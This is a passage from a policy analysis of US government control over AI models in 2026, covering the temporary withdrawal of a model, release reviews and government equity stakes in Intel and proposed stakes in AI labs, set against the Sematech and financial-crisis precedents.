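The administration described the United States as ahead in May, June and October. Because that view didn't change, it can't explain why Trump rejected a review in May and signed one in June, or why Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and then released it. At most, confidence made control easier to accept. A president who thought China was about to overtake the United States might not have let officials take one of the country's best models off the market for 18 days.

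Although the directive applied only to foreigners, it does not seem to have been meant to protect the US lead. Lutnick lifted it worldwide once Anthropic had improved the safeguards. If he had wanted to keep the model's abilities from other countries, he would have restored the model to Americans and kept the ban on foreigners.

Personal access best explains the events of May 21, when a call from a former adviser helped to stop a text in one morning after weeks of negotiation. But access did not always favour the companies that wanted fewer rules. Amazon's contact with Bessent led to the strictest measure of the year, and Bessent's concern about banks helped to persuade Wiles to take Mythos seriously. Lobbying and access can explain why policy was erratic, but they do not predict whether control would tighten or loosen overall. They also do not explain why release review, which the administration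 had rejected in January 2025, returned to the agenda in April 2026.

The danger of the models explains that well. The first restrictions followed Mythos, the directive followed a report about Fable 5's safeguards, and OpenAI's delay involved a model that was better at hacking than its predecessors. None of these steps followed news of a Chinese success or failure. As in the earlier illustrative model, a government that is as keen on speed as before can still tighten control because the technology has become more dangerous.

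The main problem with this explanation is that officials treated similar dangers differently. In the spring they watched Mythos more closely than GPT-5.5, and in June they sent Anthropic a legal order but OpenAI a request. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 weakens that suspicion but doesn't remove it, because officials still treated OpenAI more gently.

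AI companies have encouraged officials to think of their products as weapons. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the June measures cut off even close allies from a technology with military value.

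The government cannot control AI models for as long as it controlled uranium and plutonium, which were scarce and hard to make. Hacking ability spread from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and no American agency can review a model before a Chinese company publishes it for anyone to download. Holding back one model therefore delays the spread of hacking ability by a few weeks or months, which helps only if somebody uses that time to repair software.

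## US government shares in chipmakers and AI labs

In 1987, when the US government feared losing the chip industry to Japan, it gave the industry public money but took no shares. In August 2025, it took almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, which Trump thought had lost its way. On June 5, 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in the leading AI companies. The government thought the United States was behind in 1987 and 2025 and ahead in 2026, but it took or considered taking shares only in 2025 and 2026.

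### Sematech and the fear of Japan

American companies made nearly all the world's memory chips in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of them, and Intel had left the business. In February 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American forces would soon depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. The warning, which came about ten months before Congress voted any money, is evidence that officials were already worried.

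Fourteen American companies, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, founded the Sematech consortium that year to improve how they manufactured chips, while continuing to compete over the chips themselves. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supplied half of the budget of about $200 million a year. The members paid the rest, each contributing 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members were reluctant to share their best methods, and Sematech soon turned to helping the American firms that made chipmaking equipment, on which all the members depended. Federal funding ended in 1996.

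The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 had already made such cooperation less risky. It required courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than condemn it automatically. It also reduced the damages a venture might owe. Under antitrust law, anyone harmed by an illegal agreement between competitors can normally collect three times the loss. If the venture had notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a successful plaintiff could collect only the actual loss.

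The 1984 law fits the narrower claim about conduct rules fairly well, because Congress relaxed a rule for companies under pressure from a foreign rival. But American companies still sold more chips than Japanese ones in 1984, though their lead was shrinking. The Reagan administration was also easing antitrust policy in industries where Japan was no threat.

American companies regained first place in world chip sales in the early 1990s. It is unclear how much Sematech contributed, since Intel's success with processors and South Korea's entry into memory chips would have hurt Japan's position anyway. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year, more than Sematech's whole budget. The companies may have spent less because they stopped duplicating each other's work, which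 was the consortium's purpose, or because public money replaced their own.

### The price of Intel's shares

By 2025 Washington's worry had moved from Japan to Taiwan, where the most advanced chips were made. Intel was the main American alternative, and it was doing badly. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator called it a failing company and noted that its share price had dropped 60 percent in a year. Intel planned to cut its workforce by a quarter, to about 75,000, according to Fortune (2025). Trump blamed its weakness on years of bad management, saying "they got lost" (Fortune, 2025). He then described his proposal to the company: "I think you should pay us 10% of your company."

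The government bought its Intel shares with money it had already awarded the company. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Biden administration had awarded Intel grants to build factories, most of which had not yet been paid. Intel had also won money from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, describes how the agreement of August 22 turned both into payments for shares.

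| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | $5,695.0 million | 274.583 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3,174.8 million | 158.740 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8,869.8 million | 433.323 million | $20.47 |

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, which gave the government a paper gain of $4.33 a share, or $1.9 billion, as Fortune (2025) calculated. Counting the $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received would raise the government's total contribution to $11.1 billion, or about $25.60 a share, which is more than the closing price. But Intel had received those grants before anyone asked for shares in return.

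Intel thus gave up a 9.9 percent stake for money the government had already promised. In return for the shares, the government agreed to pay the CHIPS Act money sooner and lifted many of the conditions on it. According to Intel, the government also dropped its rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or to share in profits. The Secure Enclave money still depends on Intel's work for the military, and the matching shares stay in escrow until each payment arrives. If some of the money never comes, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares without paying for them.

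### Votes, a warrant and a phone call

Lutnick said before the deal that the government would hold non-voting shares. The filing describes ordinary shares with voting rights, but the Commerce Department must normally vote as Intel's board recommends. It may vote freely on proposals that would breach the agreement, make it hard for Intel to meet its obligations, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could cover many proposals. The government has no board seat and no special right to information.

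The government's strongest means of influencing Intel is a five-year warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the government's existing shares at about $24 billion in early November 2026, which works out to about $55 a share. At that price, using the warrant would gain the government roughly 240.5 million × ($55 − $20), or $8.4 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. The penalty for selling the foundry business rises with Intel's share price, so the government can discourage a sale without having a veto.

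Officials also put pressure on Intel before the deal. Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China, then met him at the White House on August 11. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents, first reported by WIRED, in which a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for instance in winning customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, yet the directors approved a deal two days later.

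Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the board and the Commerce Department, alleging extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

Shapiro's hint about customers was well founded. Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to Patterson and Mallaby. They cite The New York Times in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. A shareholder with a tenth of a company can't normally do that, but Lutnick could because the government regulates those companies and buys from them.

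The government's Intel stake was worth about $61 billion at its peak on June 22, 2026. Intel's shares then fell by 60 percent, but on paper the stake was still worth almost three times the $8.9 billion the government had invested. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan called Lutnick in August before announcing a large sale of new shares. The government approved the plan but bought none of the new shares, so its percentage would fall, whereas a government intent on controlling Intel would have had a reason to maintain it.

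### Other state holdings

The Intel deal is the largest of many. The podcast's hosts count 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, made by several departments and a federal development bank. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts about 20 companies in which the government already has a stake. They include producers of critical minerals and companies working on quantum computers. Much of the difference may be because the hosts counted announced investments and Cato counted existing stakes.

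The government had taken big stakes in companies before, but in emergencies. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, it came to own about 60 percent of General Motors and 92 percent of the insurer AIG. It sold its last shares in both within about five years and lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors. The economy faced no comparable crisis in 2025. Rebecca Patterson, one of the podcast's hosts, points out that Congress had approved the earlier rescues, but no single law authorises the present holdings.

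### Proposals for shares in AI labs

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, wanted the government to own part of the chip industry before Trump did. In 2022 Sanders voted against the CHIPS Act because it gave money to profitable companies without getting shares for taxpayers. On June 2, 2026, he announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund would give Americans dividends, voting rights and representatives on company boards.

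Three days later, Trump endorsed public stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, without naming a percentage. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, according to Lichtenberg. Two weeks earlier, he had told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else.

Sam Altman of OpenAI began privately suggesting a government stake to officials before Sanders announced the bill, and had outlined a public wealth fund in April. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company, a story also covered in Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that the talks were very preliminary and that OpenAI wanted other labs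 to hand over similar stakes. The shares might go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for children.

Divided among about 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion is $125 each. Half of OpenAI would be worth $1,250 each, if the tax itself did not reduce the company's value. Americans would not receive either amount in cash for some time, because OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

Anthropic does not appear to have taken part in talks about giving the government a stake. It has supported a similar idea in principle, through accounts that would give people a share of capital, with priority for those whose jobs AI threatens. If a company could gain protection from officials by offering shares, Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to do so, since it was in court against the Pentagon and had just spent 18 days without Fable 5.

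By early December 2026, no AI lab was publicly known to have signed such a deal, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill. Unlike Intel, the labs had no unpaid grants for officials to convert into shares, and according to Axios, a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress. One House bill would give the president's share purchases a legal framework after the fact. By contrast, the Intel lawsuit rests on the claim that the government can't own part of a listed company unless Congress agrees. A ruling on that question could matter more for the AI labs than for Intel.

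### Dividends, votes and vetoes

Government stakes in companies can carry very different rights. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government obtained a golden share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving production or jobs abroad.

| Holding or proposal | Share of the company's value | Votes and board seats | Veto |
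|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | None | One director | Over listed decisions |
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9 percent | Votes mostly tied to the board's advice, no seat | None, but a warrant that discourages one sale |
| OpenAI's reported offer, 2026 | 5 percent | Not settled in public | Not settled in public |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | From a 50 percent tax in shares | Votes and seats | In practice, if the fund holds half the votes |

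A single golden share could give officials a say over the release of models but bring in no money, while a fund that never voted its shares would do the reverse. Trump's remarks in June don't make clear which he wanted, because "partnership" could describe either.

### Arguments over public ownership

The main argument for government stakes is that AI may move income from workers to owners. Sebastian Mallaby, Patterson's co-host, makes this argument by citing how unevenly wealth is already distributed. The richest 1 percent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, and the poorer half own about 2.5 percent. If machines replace much human work, their owners will collect the profits, and a public shareholding would give the public some of them.

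Critics answer that a tax could do the same thing. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, said, "JUST. TAX. THEM." The federal government already takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable corporate profit. A 5 percent holding would add 5 percent of the remaining 79 cents, raising the public share to about 25 cents. Congress could get the same result by raising the tax rate for large AI companies. A 50 percent holding would raise the public share to about 60 cents, which no ordinary tax rate would match.

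Shares have one advantage over a profits tax because they can gain value before a company makes any profit. A company that loses money for a decade pays no profits tax during that time, but its early shareholders can still get rich. Congress could also tax the use of AI, for example by charging for each unit of text a model processes, but customers would probably pay part of that tax.

Supporters of Sanders's bill also want the public to have a say in what the companies do. The government has already shown that it can hold back a model without owning a share, so votes would matter more on questions that no law covers, such as how fast a lab automates its own research. But if the White House appointed the fund's directors, the president would control those votes. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. A government with half the board could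 have tried to settle that dispute through the board. David Sacks made a related objection on the day Trump spoke, writing that nationalization "will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward." An independent fund with members chosen for long terms would reduce this danger, though Congress would have to protect it from presidents who wanted to control its votes.

Part-ownership could also make the state a more lenient regulator, as Kalash warned. Axios raised the same conflict of interest about OpenAI. Officials were holding back the company's GPT-5.6 model when the 5 percent offer became public. The financial interest alone changes less than critics suggest, because corporate tax already gives the state a larger interest in OpenAI's profits than 5 percent of the shares would. But tax applies to every company, and its expected value isn't published daily as a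 share price is. Trump boasted of the value of the Intel shares on the day the government acquired them. A president who sees a share price as a measure of his own success may be slow to approve anything that would lower it.

Favouritism is a more immediate worry, because Lutnick has already made calls on Intel's behalf. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI hopes for similar help. He thinks its finances are weaker than they look, and that investors would expect it to win public contracts if the government held shares before the company went public. Patterson is less convinced, because OpenAI has had no trouble raising capital. OpenAI wants the other labs to be included, which partly answers the objection, because a government with 5 percent of each would have little reason to prefer one. It would still have a reason to favour all of them over a newcomer in which it owned no shares.

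Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose so much money "a bailout in a blazer", but shares the government gets for free are not quite a bailout, since no public money goes into the company. The risk of a bailout comes later, if a lab is about to fail and the government has a holding to protect.

Whether public ownership would slow AI down depends mostly on the size of the stake and on what investors expect the government to do next. Intel raised money privately with the government as its largest shareholder, so a small passive holding evidently doesn't deter all investors, but a stake of half the company might deter more of them. In theory, a one-time levy on existing shares leaves the reward for future investment unchanged, but only if investors believe that Congress will never repeat it, and labs that lose billions a year can't wait long for investors to decide. Sanders's supporters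 could accept some delay in exchange for a fairer distribution, or even welcome it if they think AI is moving too fast. Intel has warned investors of more modest risks, saying that a government shareholder might deter partners from future deals and bring extra regulation abroad, where Intel makes 76 percent of its sales.

### Revenue, rescue or control

The wish to rescue Intel explains why Washington gave the company money, but not why it took shares. The Biden administration had already awarded the grants, and Trump could have helped Intel by paying them faster and dropping the conditions. Sematech received public money for years for similar reasons, and Washington never asked its members for equity. American leaders believed the country was behind in chips both times, so that belief can't explain why Washington took equity only the second time.

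Revenue explains the shares better. Trump emphasised that the country had paid nothing for them. Raw Story's *Insider reveals 'in cash' demand behind Trump's chipmaker 'extortion' deals* (2026) reports that a former Commerce Department official told WIRED the administration wants companies to give back "in cash". This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits the terms, which gave the government a discount and left nearly all decisions to Intel's board. The warrant is the exception, because it brings in money only if Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51 percent, and its obvious purpose is to prevent that. The government did want some control over the foundry business, the one part of Intel it considered vital.

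Rescue is an even weaker explanation for government shares in the AI labs. The United States has several leading labs, and Mallaby doubts it would matter much if OpenAI disappeared. The idea also came partly from OpenAI itself. In the other cases where a state took shares, officials usually approached the firm or the firm needed saving. OpenAI was offering the government a share while the government was delaying its product, which looks more like an attempt to win goodwill.

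The bargaining theory from the oil industry fits the timing of the lab proposals better than the timing of the Intel deal, because the labs' valuations were very high in June 2026, while Intel gave up its shares when they were cheap. But Intel was in a weak bargaining position, since it could not move its factories or easily replace the government money it was waiting for.

The government may not need shares to control a company. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, while federal authorities were investigating his alleged relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman), citing Semafor, reports that Trump had joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang. Nvidia said that senior officials' input had made the board confident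 that Huang posed no national security risk. Asked whether the fall in Nvidia's share price had influenced him, Trump said "Probably so", but that the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). His influence came from being president, and a shareholding would not have given it to him, because shareholders have no vote at a board meeting.

The Intel deal counts against the broad form of the standing hypothesis, in which confident states absorb their firms, because the US government took its largest recent stake in an industry where it saw the country as weak. The AI proposals support the hypothesis, but none has been adopted so far. Sanders wanted shares in chipmakers when America was behind and in AI labs when it was ahead, and he gave the same reason both times. Trump's interest in shares was equally consistent.
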